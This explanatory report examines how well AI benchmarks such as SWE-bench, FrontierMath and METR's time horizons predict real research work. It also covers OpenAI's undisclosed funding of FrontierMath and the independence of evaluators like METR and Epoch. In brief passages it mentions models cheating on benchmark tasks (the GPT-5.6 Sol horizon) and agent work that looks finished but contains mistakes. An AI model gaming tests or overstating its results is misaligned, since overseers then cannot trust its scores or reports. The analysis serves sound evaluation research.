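The evidence is firmer for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in public software projects. The model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. Developers quoted scores on its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, in many launch announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that version, which found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer version.

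FrontierMath's record on flawed problems is about as bad. In its October 2025 article, Epoch AI conservatively assumed that about 10% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors. Its AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole set. Keeping the problems private probably made this worse, because outsiders couldn't see them and point out mistakes. The errors mostly made models look weaker than they were, whereas targeting the benchmark makes them look stronger.

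Nobody has published evidence that strong that models saw FrontierMath problems or METR's tasks in training. The closest finding is that 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which shows that models could have memorized answers but not that they did. For FrontierMath, the holdout comparisons rule out large-scale memorization but not a modest effect.

Part of the difference may be that SWE-bench is public, so anyone can check whether a model recalls its problems. Only Epoch and OpenAI can run such a check on most of FrontierMath, and only METR can run it on its private tasks. OpenAI has a stake in the result and Epoch takes OpenAI's money, so outsiders have to rely on organizations with a reason to hope that FrontierMath scores aren't inflated.

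## Do the scores still predict real work? The evidence

A model can get a high test score without cheating and still be much worse at ordinary work. Forecasters who use the time horizon or the ECI to predict automated research need to know how large this gap is and whether it is growing. Some evidence comes from tests that developers have paid little attention to, and some from OpenAI's and Google's published records of what their agents get done.

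### A test that companies paid little attention to

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks (including FrontierMath) and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code and a computer scores the accuracy of the code's predictions.

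For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. On every measure except WeirdML, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so models kept improving at a steady rate.

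Epoch points out that the measures on which progress sped up are mostly tests of programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately worked on and which a computer can grade. A computer also grades WeirdML, but progress on it did not speed up, which suggests that easy grading is not enough. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch says recent training has not focused on such conditions. This is some evidence that progress sped up most where companies trained hardest.

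The evidence is thin, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, and Epoch could have missed a modest speedup. WeirdML also places limits on models that they don't face in most work, where an agent can use tools and try again.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 covers work that a computer can't grade. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable results, according to Newsroom America, but they did much worse when the work required judgment. METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

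Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since none of the designs was useful. Two ratings a year apart are too few to estimate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

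The results suggest that a long horizon on checkable tasks overstates what a model can do in research as a whole. The cause is unclear because the judgment tasks are both new and hard to grade. Models would do badly on them if companies had trained toward METR's old tasks, but also if companies had trained on whatever a computer can grade. New tasks with checkable results could distinguish these explanations. If a model does as well on them as on old tasks of the same length, training toward the old tasks did little to inflate its horizon.

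METR did part of this test when it enlarged its suite early in 2026. GPT-5's horizon rose by about half, whereas unfamiliar tasks should have shortened it if the model had learned the original ones. This is weak evidence against heavy targeting of the original tasks, because the new tasks may resemble the old ones. The horizon would also have risen, with no change in ability, if METR's estimated lengths for the longest tasks were too high.

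METR (2026) used both kinds of task when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which can be scored largely by timing. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. If METR repeats these tests on later models, it could see whether the two kinds of ability improve at the same pace. One drawback is that past contest entries are public, though METR's constraints change the problem somewhat.

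### What agents get done at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. For the figures in its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Anthropic has not published comparable records, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

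Naam published his comparison on the day of METR's update. He uses these charts to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

He compares these with the horizons expected from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five more ECI points double the 80% horizon. The expected horizon is nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real one, and just over six hours for Google, 41 times its real one. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

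OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, although people disagree about what this means.

#### A check with OpenAI's figures

The November report by OpenAI gives enough detail for a rough check of Naam's number. From March to October, agents' success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose the tasks in each group cluster around the middle of its range, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

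| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, because he adjusted his upward and this one lies far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. At 80%, it hardly grew. Naam reports the same pattern in OpenAI's fuller data, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

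The 50% and 80% horizons grew apart because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at a fair number of short ones. A few failures that have nothing to do with length can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent's real curve has METR's typical shape, but 10% of tasks are impossible because the request is unclear or a tool is broken. Its measured 50% horizon would be too short by a factor of 1.3, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be too short by a factor of five. If more than 20% were, the agent would not reach 80% at any length.

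Naam tries to remove this effect, so his result depends heavily on how many such tasks he assumes there are. The 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparing benchmarks with real work.

OpenAI's figure points to a much later date than METR's chart. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, measured in February 2026, would reach one working month by about May 2027 if it doubled every four months. OpenAI's figure of 2 hours 13 minutes in October would reach one working month around May 2029 if it doubled every five months.

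#### Which tasks the researchers hand over

The records are a limited measure of growth because OpenAI's staff may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the agents improved, a caveat OpenAI itself gives, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers grew more ambitious and asked for three pieces of code for every monitoring job, the rate would fall to about 39% with the same model. The agents' real progress may therefore have been faster than the records suggest.

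Some of the figures may also be too high. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. The classifier may miss some of these mistakes.

TechRadar gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did worse at coding than at writing updates, even though a computer can check code more easily. The coding tasks may have been longer, or the classifier may be more lenient about writing. Still, the pattern is some evidence against the idea that ease of checking explains the whole gap between benchmarks and work.

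A horizon also measures only what an agent finishes alone, but researchers often step in. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction on a six-hour job fails by METR's standard but may still save the researcher most of a day. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research should include these cases.

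### Mathematics after Tier 4

When Epoch announced FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 6% of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The corrections of June 2026 account for part of this rise.

Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 38% of the tier had been faulty. If no model could earn a point on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%, and GPT-5.5's reported 35.4% in April would equal about 57% on the sound problems. This is probably the largest the effect could be, since some corrections may have left the expected answer unchanged. Still, treating the rise from 35.4% to 97.6% as five months of progress would overstate the gain, possibly by about half.

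Once scores on its existing problems saturated, Epoch needed harder ones. Astra solved two of the 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. The score is low because the conjectures are much harder than Tier 4's problems, which mathematicians had already solved. Grading difficulty doesn't explain it, since a computer checks the proofs.

The budget matters too. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He also says Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten tokens a line and $10 per million tokens, just writing out the long version once would cost $1,740, nearly six times the budget for an Erdős problem. If the proof holds up, a score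 of 3% is a poor guide to what the best systems can do with more money and a mathematician's help.

The fixed budget helps with forecasting because Epoch can give the next model the same $300 and compare the results. But two successes are too few to estimate a rate well, and Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Once someone publishes a proof of one of the conjectures, later models can learn it, so Epoch would have to report those models' results on the still-open conjectures separately.

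### How METR's suite saturates

When models outgrow a conventional benchmark such as FrontierMath, their scores bunch together near the top. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, two years later, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. METR's time horizons have no maximum, so they become uncertain instead when models outgrow its suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20 hours.

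Small decisions in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. At four months per doubling, a 20% cut equals five or six weeks of progress. It also lowers the recent end of the trend line, which is the part forecasters extend. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count cheating mattered far more.

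Longer tasks make METR's estimates more precise. When METR enlarged its suite, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take several weeks off for it.

An easier answer is to look at higher success rates. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus points out that METR's suite can still measure horizons at 80% or 95% success. He also argues that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

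Marcus is right that room remains at the 80% threshold. At 95%, however, one faulty task in twenty is enough to keep a perfect model from passing. Before using 95%, METR would have to be very sure that its tasks and scoring contain almost no errors.

### Four explanations of the gap

Benchmark horizons could exceed real ones for four reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would single it out |
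|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Models do worse on new tasks than on old ones, even when length, subject and grading are the same | Each model's success on matched old and new tasks |
| Easily checked tasks | Models do as well on new checkable tasks as on old ones, but worse on work that needs judgment | The same experts grading both kinds of work, with tasks of equal length |
| Saturation | Only models near the top of the suite have unreliable horizons | Adding longer tasks and measuring the same models again |
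| Human times from newcomers | Weak and strong models show a similar gap, because the unit is too long for both | Timing a company's own researchers and outside programmers on the same tasks |

Naam's comparison allows a rough estimate of how much the last two explanations matter. Because METR's suite can't reliably measure the newest models, Naam had to estimate their horizons from the ECI. If he had instead used the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, the gap would have been 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google. This comparison is cautious because newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview.

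METR's human times come from skilled programmers who were new to the projects. Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten reduces it to 1.5 times for OpenAI and 2.7 times for Google. At four months per doubling, that is between two and six months of progress.

So saturation and newcomers' times could together explain most of the gap without any targeting, but only if both effects are close to their largest plausible size. It also isn't clear that dividing by ten is fair, because in September OpenAI described its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. The adjustment is right if the classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the code, since those would be shorter than METR's times. If it estimates times for a newcomer, the two sets are already comparable, and a gap of 15 times or more needs another explanation. OpenAI could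 settle this by timing some of its researchers on a sample of the tasks.

Random variation among METR's testers matters little here. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons. An error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the testers were mostly newcomers to the projects, so the differences among them don't show how much faster an insider would be. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data.

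Human time may also be a poorer guide to difficulty outside METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian, who recomputed METR's horizons, found that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks overall. But they note that METR found only a weak link on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant work. If task length predicts success poorly, the success curve is nearly flat, so a small change in success moves the horizon a long way. The curve through OpenAI's October figures is flatter than METR's typical one, which fits a weaker link between task length and success. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real work, so it can't settle whether they do.

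*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles and cautions that the resulting time horizons depend on which people are timed as the human baseline and on the family of tasks.

The effects of targeting and of easily checked tasks are harder to estimate. The steady progress on WeirdML favors targeting as the explanation, because a computer can grade the benchmark and companies have not trained for its conditions. The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks fit both explanations. OpenAI's low success rates on code count somewhat against easy checking as the main reason for the gap between scores and real work.

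If METR's horizon doubles every four months and the one in OpenAI's records every five, the gap between them widens by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Targeting can't have inflated METR's horizon much faster than that rough limit, unless researchers were giving the agents easier tasks over time. OpenAI's warning about changing requests leaves this possible, but researchers who trust their agents more are likelier to give them harder work. In that case the gap is widening more slowly, and targeting could have added less. The estimate covers one company and seven months, and its October curve is based on two groups of tasks.

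## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, but neither organization said so when the benchmark appeared. The public learned of the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%. Epoch explained a month later what OpenAI had received in return.

### How the arrangement came out

Epoch published the paper introducing FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. The first four versions did not mention OpenAI. Epoch posted a fifth on 20 December, a few hours before OpenAI presented o3. That version added a footnote, which The Decoder quotes: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

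Epoch AI later said its contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it before the o3 announcement, which came about six weeks later.

The footnote acknowledged OpenAI's "support", which could have meant advice or a small grant. It left out that OpenAI owned the problems and had the answers to a test on which it was about to report a record, the facts that readers of the o3 announcement most needed to know.

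In mid-January 2025 a contractor who had worked on FrontierMath complained on LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI had a large part of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. News sites covered the story within days. When *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) appeared as a Fortune newsletter, OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems in training o3. Epoch then published a clarification that set out the main terms of the arrangement.

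### The terms

According to Epoch AI, the agreement worked as follows:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark, and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. OpenAI owns those 50 too and can read the questions.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
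- Epoch may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor.
- Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, though not which one.

The rule on sharing let OpenAI block its competitors' access to the problems. If Anthropic or Google had asked Epoch for them on the same conditions, Epoch would have needed OpenAI's consent.

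This list does not include the promise not to train on the problems. Besiroglu had called it a verbal agreement, and Epoch did not mention it in the clarification. A written promise would have been more useful here than in an ordinary license, because a licensee has to respect the data owner's wishes and OpenAI was itself the owner.

Epoch's early statements about the 50 withheld solutions were also confusing. Besiroglu described a holdout set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", as if it were ready, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Bruce, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, added this correction to a summary of the affair on 19 January.

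Montti, writing for Search Engine Journal, quotes Glazer's account of how Epoch would fill the holdout set. Epoch would draw the problems at random from a larger batch that it was about to add to FrontierMath, and would write and check them as before. The problems had to be new because OpenAI already had the solutions to the old ones. A random draw makes the holdout problems comparable with the rest of the new batch, but they may still differ in difficulty from the older problems, since the problem writers or their idea of a hard problem may have changed. That weakens any comparison between a model's scores on the holdout set and on the older problems.

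### What the mathematicians knew

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch asked them not to email problems or write them up in shared online editors. The contractor said most contributors thought that only Epoch would hold the problems and run the tests. This was reasonable, because people don't usually take such precautions with material that an AI company will receive.

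Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but had not done so systematically. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, June 2025) that Epoch had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Carina Hong, a mathematics student who had spoken to contributors, said six of them had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. These six are about a tenth of the contributors and may not be typical, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk. Epoch has acknowledged that many contributors were unaware of the details.

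Contributors had several reasons to care:

- Some were worried about the dangers of AI and had hoped FrontierMath would warn the public of new abilities. They would not have wanted to give an AI developer a better instrument for improving its models.
- People often accept less money from a nonprofit than they would from a company. The contractor raised this point, calling it relatively minor. Epoch paid roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem, and some contributors might have asked OpenAI for more.
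- Mathematicians had put their names to a paper without knowing who had paid for the work it described. The contractor believed that some of the named authors were in this position.

If the contributors had known about OpenAI's funding, they could have refused to take part, whether or not anyone could check OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems.

### The case against the arrangement

Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of claims that AI is close to human-level intelligence, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and made the company look closer to that goal than it was. According to Meyer, he wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangement with Epoch and how far it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. He also asked about data augmentation, which means generating new training examples from existing ones. He said nobody should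 take OpenAI seriously until it answered.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, answered part of this within days. In the statement that bruce reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath problems, on data derived from or inspired by them, or on any data aimed at the benchmark. He also wrote that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce.

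If McAleese's account is accurate, OpenAI did not train on the test, practice on similar problems to prepare for it, or pick a version of o3 by its score. The remaining way to raise the score was through the test settings, and OpenAI did give o3 an unusually large amount of computing for the 25% result. The account is specific enough that a colleague could contradict it, which makes it more credible than a general denial. But it comes from the company whose score is in question, and it covers only o1 and o3. OpenAI had the problems for much longer while it was developing its later models.

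Critics also worried that OpenAI could use the test to choose between training methods without breaking its promise. This was probably of little use in 2024, because the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath, or about six problems in 300, and small experimental models would have solved fewer. A better training method might have raised the count from six to nine, but luck could easily have done the same. Once models could solve a quarter or half of the problems, the test became a much better guide for developers, and OpenAI's exclusive access became more valuable.

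### Epoch's defense

Epoch AI defended taking the money but apologized for the secrecy. It said a benchmark of this size is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI argued that working with companies makes a benchmark more influential, and it cited the holdout set and its freedom to test any model and publish the results.

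The argument about cost is plausible but hard to check. At $300 to $1,000 each, 300 problems would have cost $90,000 to $300,000, excluding salaries and the cost of checking the problems. One outside estimate, based on Epoch's job advertisements, put the total between $400,000 and $2 million, but it assumed about 1,000 problems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the amounts of large donations but not the value of its contracts, so it doesn't show what OpenAI paid.

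The same list shows that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch $4.1 million in general support in April 2024. Even the top of the outside estimate would have been about half of that. Epoch could perhaps have built a smaller FrontierMath without OpenAI by giving up other work.

The stronger objection is that the cost argument justifies having a sponsor but not hiding one. Epoch could have taken the same money and told the contributors that an AI company was paying, which its contract allowed. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to say more. OpenAI might have withdrawn if Epoch had insisted on naming it from the start. But OpenAI gave permission to be named within weeks of the benchmark's release, which suggests that it did not need to keep its name secret for long.

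### Disclosure, access and publication

To work out what went wrong and what didn't, it helps to ask whether Epoch and OpenAI disclosed the sponsorship, who could see the problems, and who controlled the publication of results.

The arrangement failed on disclosure. The public did not learn the sponsor's name for six weeks, or about OpenAI's ownership and access for about eleven. OpenAI shares the blame for the first delay, because its contract stopped Epoch from naming it. But Epoch had accepted that contract, and bruce asked what it had done to improve the terms before signing. Epoch did not address this in its clarification. Epoch alone was responsible for not telling contributors, since the contract did not require it to keep this from them. That failure was more harmful, because mathematicians can't take back problems that OpenAI has already read.

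The arrangement also handled access badly, because one competitor could see most of the answers and veto anyone else's access. The damage to the scores appears to have been limited, at least up to March 2026, when Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the held-out problems and on the rest. Even so, Sevilla acknowledged in June 2025 that OpenAI's access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Exclusive access therefore also hurts a sponsor that wants people to believe its scores. Competitors can get scores without seeing the problems, since Epoch can test their models. In 2026, for example, Google DeepMind engaged Epoch to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

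The arrangement's terms on publication were much better. Epoch could test whatever it liked and publish scores without OpenAI's approval. In April 2025 it reported a much lower score for the public version of o3 than OpenAI had announced for an earlier version, which is the best evidence that OpenAI didn't control the results. However, OpenAI's own role was important to disclose, and OpenAI controlled that disclosure until the day it announced a record score.

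Epoch was free to publish, but other researchers could not check the answers because Epoch could not share the problems. Epoch's own review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Any private benchmark is hard for outsiders to check, but Epoch could have let a few independent mathematicians inspect the set if OpenAI had agreed.

### New rules

In its clarification, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. These promises first applied to Tier 4, the harder set that OpenAI had also commissioned. In 2025, Epoch gathered several dozen mathematicians for a two-day meeting to finish the set, and each had to bring a problem from their own research. The event's website told applicants that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath and had access to the problems "for evaluations",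 except for a held-out set.

Sevilla went further in the essay of June 2025, committing Epoch to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equitable access, either by publishing a benchmark or by selling access to any company. He also said Epoch planned to name the funders clearly whenever it released a benchmark. These promises did not cover Tier 4, which Epoch released a few weeks later with OpenAI as the only company with access.

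Epoch has also changed its criteria for choosing clients. In June 2025 Sevilla listed five questions that Epoch asks about a possible partner, including whether it can publish the work and whether the price is fair. By late 2026 the list in *Our funding* included a sixth question, whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. The 2024 contract allowed Epoch to publish scores but not to name its sponsor, so the new question, read strictly, would probably have ruled that contract out.

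### Who owns and sees the problems now

The terms differ among the four sets of problems that carry the FrontierMath name.

| Set | Owner | What OpenAI has | What other companies can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | OpenAI | All 290 private problems and 237 solutions, as of March 2026 | The ten public problems |
| Tier 4 | Presumably OpenAI, which commissioned it | 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, as of March 2026 | The two public problems |
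| Open Problems | Epoch | The public problems, plus the checking programs, which it bought | The same, if they pay |
| Erdős | Anyone can use it | The public problems and code | The same |

The corrections of June 2026 made these counts out of date, but Epoch AI still states on its page for the corrected version that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and refers readers to a statement on conflicts of interest. OpenAI also engaged Epoch for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, which may be the review that led to the corrections. It is reasonable for a test's owner to pay to fix it, and the corrections helped every company's models. But OpenAI may have had a role in both the original set and its correction before it announced a 97.6% score on Tier 4.

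#### Open Problems

Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems was the first FrontierMath set to follow the new rules. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funded a pilot in December 2025, and the full set came out in July 2026. Epoch describes the collection as developed independently and "owned solely by Epoch". Anyone can read the problems. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and promised in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to grant that access uniformly and to no one exclusively.

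OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, so it again had something that no competitor had. Unlike in 2024, competitors could have bought it too, and Epoch disclosed the sale from the start.

The verifiers are also less of a risk than a file of answers. Nobody knew the solutions, so OpenAI could not have trained a model to repeat them. Having the verifiers does let OpenAI work faster, because a model can try thousands of times and have each attempt checked automatically, whereas a company without them has to email a candidate solution to Epoch and wait for a reply. This could help OpenAI solve a problem first. The solution would still be real mathematics, and Epoch waits for a mathematician to confirm it before adding it to the official count.

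Selling access can also shrink the benchmark. Epoch retires each problem that an AI solves, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery. A company that buys the verifiers and solves a problem therefore removes it from the test for everyone. Epoch says this is one reason it charges for access, since it has to pay mathematicians for replacements.

#### The Erdős set

Epoch went furthest with the 68 Erdős conjectures it released in September 2026, publishing the problems, the code for running the test and the settings (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Any company can run the test itself, and Lean checks the proofs, so nobody needs a private answer key or a paid verifier.

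OpenAI's model still got more of Epoch's attention than its rivals did. Epoch tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release and, after the official run, made many more attempts with it on larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch did not report extra attempts for Claude. But it published Astra's additional results separately and kept its official score at 3%, so readers can compare the models on equal budgets.

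Publishing everything creates a different problem, because solutions become public too. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That would leave 51 for a fair comparison involving a model trained on data up to the end of October.

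## Are METR and Epoch AI still neutral?

Epoch AI was criticized over FrontierMath because it took a developer's money without disclosing it. METR takes no money from developers, but people also question its neutrality because it relies on them for access to unreleased models and internal data.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors' distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance is useful here. An auditor is independent in fact if the client's interests do not affect its conclusions, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see no reason to doubt this. An accountant who owns shares in a client may still judge the client's books honestly, but investors can't verify this, so the profession forbids owning the shares.

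A launch citation can make an evaluator look less independent without making it less independent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post opened with a FrontierMath score and later quoted Epoch's Greg Burnham, but this didn't change Epoch's problems or its grading. Still, readers who see Epoch's benchmark and one of its staff in an advertisement may think Epoch is a partner in the launch, especially if they know that OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch can decline to give quotes, but it can't stop a company from citing a score.

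Over time, citations could also affect evaluators' actual independence. Prominence helps evaluators raise money and hire, so they benefit from producing figures that companies like to quote. Epoch might come to favor benchmarks that yield one impressive number, or METR might rush to publish a time horizon for a popular model. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since there are always respectable reasons to measure one thing before another. METR's refusal to stand behind any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence against this, since a number would have attracted attention.

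### METR's money, staff and access

METR is funded by donations. It refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, an article in the Argentine news outlet El Destape. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and groups connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

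Companies give METR free model access and tokens. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy the tokens it needs to test public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or companies' internal data. It therefore depends on developers much more for access than for money.

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations since March 2023 and labels 19 of them partnerships. The other three cover downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The time horizon depends less on developers, because METR can measure a public model without their help. METR's rule is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number, which gives the developer no say over the result.

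METR's staff also have ties to the developers. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She built up the team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. The team became a separate organization in 2023. Other staff have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have trained AI models know where a test can go wrong, but they may also be slow to think badly of former colleagues.

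David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticized METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Part of this worry is about shared beliefs more than favors for a company. Anthropic's leaders believe that AI is dangerous, and if METR's donors and staff mostly hold similar beliefs, they may be too ready to accept evidence of danger, which a rule against taking company money doesn't prevent.

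Auditors would probably notice another problem, which they call self-review. METR has advised developers on their safety policies and now judges whether developers have reached the thresholds in such policies. An adviser who helped design a threshold may be reluctant to conclude that it was flawed. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Few people outside the companies know enough to write such a standard, but METR has helped write rules for its own work.

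### The review of Anthropic

METR's deepest look inside a developer so far is its review of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. METR conducted the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

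The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing use, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of how much code AI had written. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks was about twice what it was before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, which implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

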